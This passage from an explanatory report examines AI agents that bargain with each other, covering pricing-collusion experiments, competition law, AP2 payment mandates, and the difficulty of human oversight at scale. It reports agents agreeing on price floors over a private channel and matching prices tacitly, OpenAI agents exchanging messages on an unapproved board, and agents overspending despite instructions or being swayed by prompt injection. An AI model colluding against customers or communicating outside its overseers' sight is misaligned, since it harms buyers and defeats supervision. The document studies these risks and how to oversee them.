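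This was a full negotiation, with a proposal, terms and an acceptance, and the losing agents kept to the agreement. But as *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, two of the three users lost what they had asked for. Their agents had instructions to rewrite a program, not to decide whose wishes should prevail. The performance test also favoured the user whose agent had proposed it, whereas drawing lots would have given each user one chance in three.

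The experiment doesn't show how often agents would come into conflict in ordinary use, because Anthropic deliberately set contradictory tasks, gave the agents the power to lock each other out, and tested only its own models. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test but doesn't describe the case.

Agents that can't communicate may do even worse. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Hammond and colleagues cite a similar test, GovSim, in which language models share a resource such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In both tests, an agreement to take turns or limit the catch would have helped everybody.

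### How a price can carry a message

Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. Anthropic tested for both in a pricing game where three to eight agents sold the same good, had the same wholesale cost, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One agent remarked in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

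Anthropic calls both results collusion, but the second is less clearly so. When several sellers offer the same product at the same cost, ordinary competition also pushes them towards one price, just above cost. So equal prices are a sign of collusion only if they are well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't state how high they were.

Agents can still communicate to some extent through their prices. Suppose both delivery companies charge 6 a parcel and show their prices online. At six in the morning, the first fleet's agent raises its price to 7. The second fleet's agent can match the rise, so that both earn more per parcel, or stay at 6 and take the first fleet's customers. If the second agent hasn't matched the rise by seven o'clock, the first goes back to 6. The rise works like an offer that expires, and a later price cut can punish a rival for undercutting.

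Sending this signal costs the first fleet money, because it loses sales while it waits. If it normally sells 20 parcels an hour at a profit of 2 each, an hour's wait could cost it 40. With software that checks prices every minute, the same attempt costs less than 1. Fast software also makes undercutting less tempting, since a rival can match a lower price before many customers have switched.

People signalled through prices long before agents did. In 1992 the US Justice Department accused eight airlines of using a shared fare database to announce fare rises in advance. An airline could then withdraw a rise if its rivals didn't match it. The airlines settled the case.

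### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The airlines' managers understood the purpose of a high fare. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, asked whether programs could arrive at high prices by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the two prices that the sellers charged in the last round, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.

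After each round the program updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the weight it gives to the future, normally 0.95. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. It has no instructions to cooperate and no way to send messages.

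Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for normal competition to 100% for a monopoly that owned both sellers. The programs' profits ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learned and explored. If a unit costs 10 in this market, the competitive price is about 14.70 and the monopoly price about 19.20. At 85% on the scale, each seller earns about 44% more than under competition.

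High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Stronger evidence is that a price cut set off a temporary price war, after which the programs gradually returned to high prices. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a price cut, kept their prices close to the competitive level. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16%, and much of what remained could be due to rounding, since the programs could charge only 15 prices.

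The most common objection is that learning takes too long. In a typical setting the programs needed 850,000 rounds to reach stable behavior, which would take about eight years at one round every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that a company could train its program in a simulation within seconds. But when the researchers paired programs with rivals they had not trained against, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

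The simulated market was also simpler than most real ones. Its demand and costs stayed fixed, and both sellers used the same kind of program. When the researchers relaxed some of these assumptions one at a time, collusion weakened but did not disappear. The profit gain fell most, to less than 60%, when an extra seller entered and left at random.

The German petrol market provides some evidence. Many stations there began using adaptive pricing software around 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. In the underlying study, by Assad and colleagues, margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted the software. That fits collusion better than it fits software that simply sets prices well. However, the economists couldn't see which stations had adopted the software, so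 they inferred this from changes in how the stations set prices.

### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model can set prices in a market without first training in it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each round, an agent saw prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, along with its own sales and profits and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't suggest colluding or mention that the competitor was a program.

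Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that profit came first, and the other added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and total profits close to those of a monopoly. The sentence about charging less seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. It gave them no new information, because agents with the first prompt could also state this when asked.

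The agents' notes suggest that they set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in the notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers reset earlier runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Worry about a price war can therefore raise prices, but so few sentences mentioned one that other causes probably contributed.

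The objection about learning time doesn't apply to these agents, since 300 rounds of daily pricing would take less than a year. The market is still artificial, with two sellers and perfectly visible prices. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold with GPT-5.2, random changes in demand, unequal sellers and a mixture of pricing programs. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

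Agents can also collude by avoiding competition with each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and the market set the prices. The agents divided the market between them without being told to and without communicating directly. Similarly, one delivery company's fleet might gradually stop serving the north of the town while the other company's fleet stops serving the south.

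The robustness of the effect is still open to dispute. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a work on the fragility of collusion between AI agents and another on "collusion by mistake", in which sellers charge too much because they misunderstand their market.

### What counts as an agreement in law

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion as high prices produced by algorithms that nobody designed to collude. Competition law is poorly suited to this because it mostly depends on whether companies agreed. The main US statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Two shopkeepers don't break either law merely by watching each other's windows and charging the same high price.

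Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this tolerance. People find tacit collusion very hard to achieve, and courts would have trouble finding a remedy, since they can hardly order a shopkeeper to ignore a competitor's prices. Pricing programs weaken only the first reason. They also leave investigators little evidence. The Q-learning programs exchanged no messages, and the prompt that led to the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment only repeated an ordinary business goal.

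Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a manager. To test a language model, they would need the exact model, prompt and notes, because small differences in wording change the prices. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that saying "The model did it" does not count as compliance.

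Recent cases mostly concern competitors that share software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, for using landlords' confidential data to advise their competitors. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and any such data it used to train the software would have to be at least a year old. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, which supplied their pricing software. The court held that the hotels' separate licences for the same software didn't in themselves restrain trade.

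Two states have since changed their laws. In January 2026, California expressly banned companies from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and from coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. Plaintiffs there also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further, but only for rented homes. It treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data. Prosecutors can therefore concentrate on what the software does instead of proving that the landlords made a deal.

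None of these changes clearly covers two companies whose separate agents read public prices and keep their own high. California's definition of a shared algorithm might include a language model that both companies use, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion. The messages in Anthropic's private channel would be much better evidence of an agreement. Even then, a court would have to decide whether two companies can conspire through a conversation that no employee knew about.

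### Negotiation or parallel adaptation?

There is a good case that silent pricing agents don't negotiate at all. Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Two fleets that use the same model might likewise both raise their prices to 7 after reading the same news about fuel. A Q-learning program doesn't represent its rival as a rival, since the other price is one more feature of the situation. Its table of estimates also can't make or answer a proposal in any obvious sense, which is the least that Jennings and colleagues require of a negotiator.

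The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied adapted to each other rather than merely acting in parallel. When a program was matched with a new partner, most of its gain in profit disappeared. If it had learned only that high prices are profitable, it would have kept most of that gain, so each pair must have worked out its own way of coordinating. Such adaptation can look much like bargaining from outside.

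Language-model agents come closer to negotiating, because they write notes about how a competitor might respond. If one agent raises its price to see whether another will follow, and the other follows because it understands this, they have exchanged an offer and an acceptance without words. But an agent may also avoid cutting its price because it has read many warnings about price wars. A regulator looking only at prices can't distinguish these two cases, and even a competitive seller responds to a rival's price cut.

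There is no such doubt when agents communicate through a channel, as they did to agree on price floors and to hold the programming contest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

Cutting off communication would have prevented the explicit price floors, but also the truces. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* predicts that it will be difficult to get agents to cooperate while keeping them from colluding. The agents that flooded the job queue needed to talk to each other, and the sellers with the private channel used that same ability against their customers.

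## How can people supervise bargaining between machines?

Anyone who read the messages in which Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices would have spotted the problem at once. But if a company's agents held 10,000 negotiations a day, each with eight messages that took a minute each to read, reading them all would take about 1,330 hours, a full working day for 167 people.

If the company's staff read a random 5% instead, the work falls to 67 hours. But suppose ten of the 10,000 negotiations are harmful. Each has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95^10, or 60%, and the staff have only a 40% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to read about 26% of the negotiations.

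Sampling works better against recurring faults. If a flaw in a prompt causes ten harmful deals every day, checking a 5% sample of all deals gives a 92% chance of finding at least one harmful one within five days, though by then the agents will have made 50 harmful deals.

A program could also pick out suspicious negotiations for people to read. If it flags nine of the ten harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones, the staff have 209 to read, which takes 28 hours. Only one flagged negotiation in 23 is harmful, so they will spend most of that time reading harmless ones. Preventing as many harmful deals as possible before the bargaining starts takes less staff time.

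### Limits signed in advance

A limit in an agent's prompt is weak protection, since some language models have overspent despite firm instructions. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) therefore puts the limits in signed files that other companies check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may spend and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it refers to a particular purchase.

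AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. With some invented details, the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples* would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates for these shoes, from either of two named shops, for less than $100, by Friday. It adds its own public key, so that no other agent can use them.
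2. A screen with no language model behind it shows the user these limits. She confirms them with her fingerprint, the software behind the screen signs the mandates, and she can leave.
3. When the price drops, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this basket and signs them with its own key. They include a hash of the shop's record, so nobody can use them for a different basket.
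5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and issues a token for this purchase only.
6. The shop checks the basket against the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandates.
7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the user is present at the end, she approves the finished basket herself. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign for her after she has confirmed, but then the shop has to trust the provider.

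AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model as a possible attacker. The checks have to run in ordinary code, even at a shop that uses its own agent, and according to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a limit that the checking program doesn't recognise counts as failed. The checks will therefore block the payment if a seller talks the agent into paying $150, but they will allow it to pay $99 for shoes that cost $70 elsewhere, because that purchase is within the limits.

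An agent might also try to use one mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting a mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. But payment companies may reject overlapping mandates under AP2 and don't have to, so this protection depends partly on the agent's own software. For regular purchases, a mandate can set a total budget and a frequency, such as once a month, up to 12 times.

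The fleets would need other limits for a depot lease. AP2 lets anyone define a new kind of limit if they specify how to check it. A maximum term of one year would be easy to add, but an instruction to stay on good terms with the neighbours would not, because no program can check it. AP2 also doesn't yet cover agents passing their mandates to other agents, so a broker's agent would need some other proof of authority.

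The shop doesn't need to see the spending limit, since it is in the Payment Mandate. But if a shop acts as its own payment processor, it might learn the customer's limit. That would be too late to affect this sale, but the shop could use the limit to set a price for her next one.

### Calling a person during the talks

A company can require a person to approve any deal above a certain value. If its agents make 10,000 deals a day, 2% exceed the threshold, and a person needs five minutes to review each one, the approvals take about 17 hours of work a day. Lowering the threshold so that 10% of deals need approval raises this to about 83 hours.

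An approval threshold catches large mistakes but not small ones that add up. It also gives agents a reason to split deals. If approval starts at 500, an agent can avoid it by placing two orders of 450 instead of one of 900. A weekly limit on the total spent with each partner would catch this. The threshold should also stay secret, since a seller who knows it can charge 499 to avoid review.

Other reasons to call a person include a new partner, a term the company has never accepted before, and a deal that would be hard to undo. Ordinary code can recognise a new partner, but spotting an unusual term in prose may require a language model, and a prompt injection could make the model miss it.

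Under AP2, the shop or the card company can also bring the user back into the decision. If either can't verify one of her limits, it can return an error, and she then has to approve the final purchase herself. The shop can also require her confirmation if it isn't sure it can supply what she wants, which is useful because it knows its stock better than her agent does. But a shop that benefits from the sale has little reason to ask whether she really wants the item.

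The bargaining may also leave too little time to consult a person. The fleets' offers expired after five minutes, so a manager who replied after an hour would be too late. Her agent could accept "subject to approval", but this binds only the other side. The first company could hold the second to a price of 75 while looking for a cheaper offer, and the second would probably want payment for waiting.

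An emergency stop has a similar problem. If the protocol doesn't let agents withdraw offers, a company that halts all its agents is still bound by any unexpired offer that somebody accepts. A protocol could let a stop cancel every open offer, but a company could then use the stop to escape offers it regretted.

### Records, audits and compensation

After a deal, supervision depends on a record that neither side can change without being detected. One way to create this is to include in each signed message a hash of the previous message. If the first company later changes 75 to 65 in its copy of the third message, that message's hash will no longer match the one in the fourth message, which the second company signed. A company could still delete the last messages from its record and claim that the talks ended earlier, so the two sides should also give the latest hash to a third party.

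AP2 uses hashes in a similar way to settle disputes. An investigator recalculates the hash of the shop's basket record and checks that both mandates refer to it and that the receipts refer to the mandates. If the customer says she never agreed to pay $120, the files show what limit she approved. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the files, how to retrieve them or who decides the dispute.

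These files also don't cover the haggling. If the seller's agent falsely claimed that two other buyers were waiting, the claim would appear only in the messages. Even a signed message would prove that the agent sent the claim, but not that the claim was untrue.

An audit of many deals can reveal patterns that no single deal shows, such as an agent that always takes the first offer or a supplier that wins every contract by a small margin. But by the time an auditor finds such a pattern, it is too late to prevent the deals that formed it.

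Compensation is easiest for card purchases. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. These wouldn't help with a depot lease. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* describes a payments company's money-back guarantee against risks specific to agents, but it protects merchants rather than their customers. A refund also won't restore the second fleet's own yard if the fleet has given it up.

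### When both agents obey and the result is still harmful

Suppose two delivery companies each give their agent a mandate that allows at most 30 vans an hour on School Lane, which can safely take 40 in total. The agents agree that both fleets will leave the depot between eight and nine, because this frees the bays for a second loading. Sixty vans then pass the school as the children arrive. Each company's supervisor checks the mandate and finds that the agent obeyed it.

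Tighter limits on each fleet would guarantee a total within 40 only if they added up to no more than 40, for example 20 each. But limits of 20 would stop the first fleet from sending 30 vans on a morning when the second needs only 5, although 35 vans would do no harm. Separate limits therefore either allow some harmful combinations or forbid some harmless ones. A limit on the total avoids both problems, but whoever enforces it has to know what both fleets are doing.

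The same applies to prices. Each company might allow its agent to charge from 5 to 8 a parcel, and both agents might settle at 7 and stay there, as sellers' agents have done in experiments. AP2's list of threats includes stolen payment tokens and double spending, but not harm that two agents cause outsiders while both obey their mandates.

Both companies have a copy of the timetable, so either could add up the vans. But neither has much reason to check whether a deal that saves it money harms other people. If ten fleets each send six vans under separate deals, no company has all the figures.

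A platform that carries the messages could add up the figures and block a deal before it became final, much as a coded arbiter compares both sides' price limits. But a platform that earns a fee on each deal loses that fee when it blocks one, and the agents could finish negotiating elsewhere.

An independent auditor has less to gain from the deals, but needs records from both companies and usually sees them only after the deals are made. An auditor hired by two competitors must also keep each one's confidential figures from the other. A regulator can demand records from companies that would never volunteer them, including some that had no contact with each other, and can act for the parents on School Lane. But few regulators have the staff to follow thousands of deals a day.

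Stock markets have already dealt with trading at this speed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation, partly because they had to piece together records from many firms. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges to build a single database of share orders. No comparable database exists for bargaining agents, and one would be harder to build because a share order has a few standard fields, while a depot lease can contain almost any terms.

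Such a database would also conflict with privacy. AP2 divides its records so that the shop and the payment companies each receive only what they need, and it joins the records only if there is a dispute. This protects customers, but it means nobody routinely sees the whole purchase.

An overseer can answer some questions without seeing everything. The fleets could use secure computation to add up their vans and reveal only whether the total exceeds 40. Somebody would still have to choose that threshold and make the fleets run the check.

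### Does a person's approval still mean anything?

The case for human approval is that it leaves the final decision to someone who can refuse and must answer for it. A person may also notice something that no rule anticipated. For example, a manager might realise that a shared depot would let a competitor's drivers read the labels on her customers' parcels.

Critics of human approval say it slows every deal and soon becomes a habit. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads work on digital identity at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has warned of "consent exhaustion", according to Biometric Update. Research on other kinds of checking supports his warning, though he was not reporting a measurement.

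In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who has dismissed 20 useless warnings may not read the next one carefully.

Harmful negotiations are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the staff who read the 209 flagged negotiations missed 30% of the nine harmful ones, about three would get through, in addition to the one the program hadn't flagged. The miss rate for contracts could be higher or lower than for images.

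Approvers may also lack the information they need to refuse a bad deal. In Anthropic's office market, people with weaker agents hardly seemed to notice the disadvantage. A manager who sees only a final price of 85 can't tell that a better agent would have got 75.

In sessions with coding agents that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A similar division might suit bargaining, with people choosing the goals and limits and agents choosing the offers. But coding differs from bargaining in that a programmer can test the finished code and has no opposing party who profits from her mistakes.

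Human approval is probably most useful when people use it sparingly. Someone who reviews 1,000 deals in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each, which makes approval a formality. That hour would be better spent on the mandate that governs all 1,000 deals, or on the dozen strangest ones. A company can also test its approvers by including a few deals it knows are bad, as airports do when they show baggage screeners fake images of weapons.

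### Negotiating norms and agent certificates

Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026). NDTV Profit, summarising the article, attributes this to two people familiar with the company's thinking and reports that Anthropic declined to comment. The company reportedly wants to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome, and to develop "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests.

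Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should consult its user during the talks, and how it can judge other agents' reliability without growing ever more suspicious. Another idea is a signed document that confirms the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Realtid compares this to a power of attorney. The document would resemble AP2's mandates but cover the agent's conduct as well as its spending.

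Such norms could resemble the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers. Under those rules, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. According to the official commentary, statements about what price a client would accept don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact. Under a similar rule, the second fleet's agent could claim that it would never go below 75, but it couldn't invent a rival tenant. Lawyers have a reason to comply because they can lose their licence. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty would have to fall on the company that runs or supplies it.

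In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) asks who protects users when companies set the rules themselves. A company that supplies agents to both sides of a deal has a reason to want them to cooperate, but a user paying for a tough negotiator may not want that.

Anthropic has suggested certification, which would let somebody else check the agents. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers also point to American stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price for their clients, and suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test could compare rankings, as the book experiment did, but somebody would have to decide what score is good enough. Testing agents one at a time also couldn't detect the problem on School Lane.

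Ant International has its own certificate, the Agent Trust Rating, which covers what an agent is authorised to do. The company has begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to identify agents, through a platform convened by Singapore's monetary authority.

### Which of this is in force?

Some of these controls are already in use on a small scale. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a real cup of coffee under instructions the customer had recorded beforehand. In June 2026, Mastercard introduced a product that lets a business set spending limits for its agents, enforces them at the moment of payment and keeps a record of each transaction. The company has completed a pilot in Singapore. Both cases involved payment within limits, without bargaining over the terms.

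Most of the rest is voluntary or unfinished. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, where working groups will continue to develop it. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo asked for comments by 30 September and describes the draft as a basis for a possible specification.

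The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 and asked for comments on agent security and on how to identify and authorise agents, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST received about 650 responses to its paper on identity. It is still working out basic requirements, such as how to tell an agent from a person and establish who delegated a task to it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work isn't binding, though its frameworks often influence what supervisors and government buyers expect.

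Contract law, competition law and card regulations already apply to deals that agents make, so Anthropic overstated the gap when it wrote in April that the legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". EU data protection law also gives people some protection against decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. When the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can usually still demand that a human review it. An applicant whose salary an employer's agent had set might be able to use this right, but the two delivery companies could not, because it belongs only to individuals.
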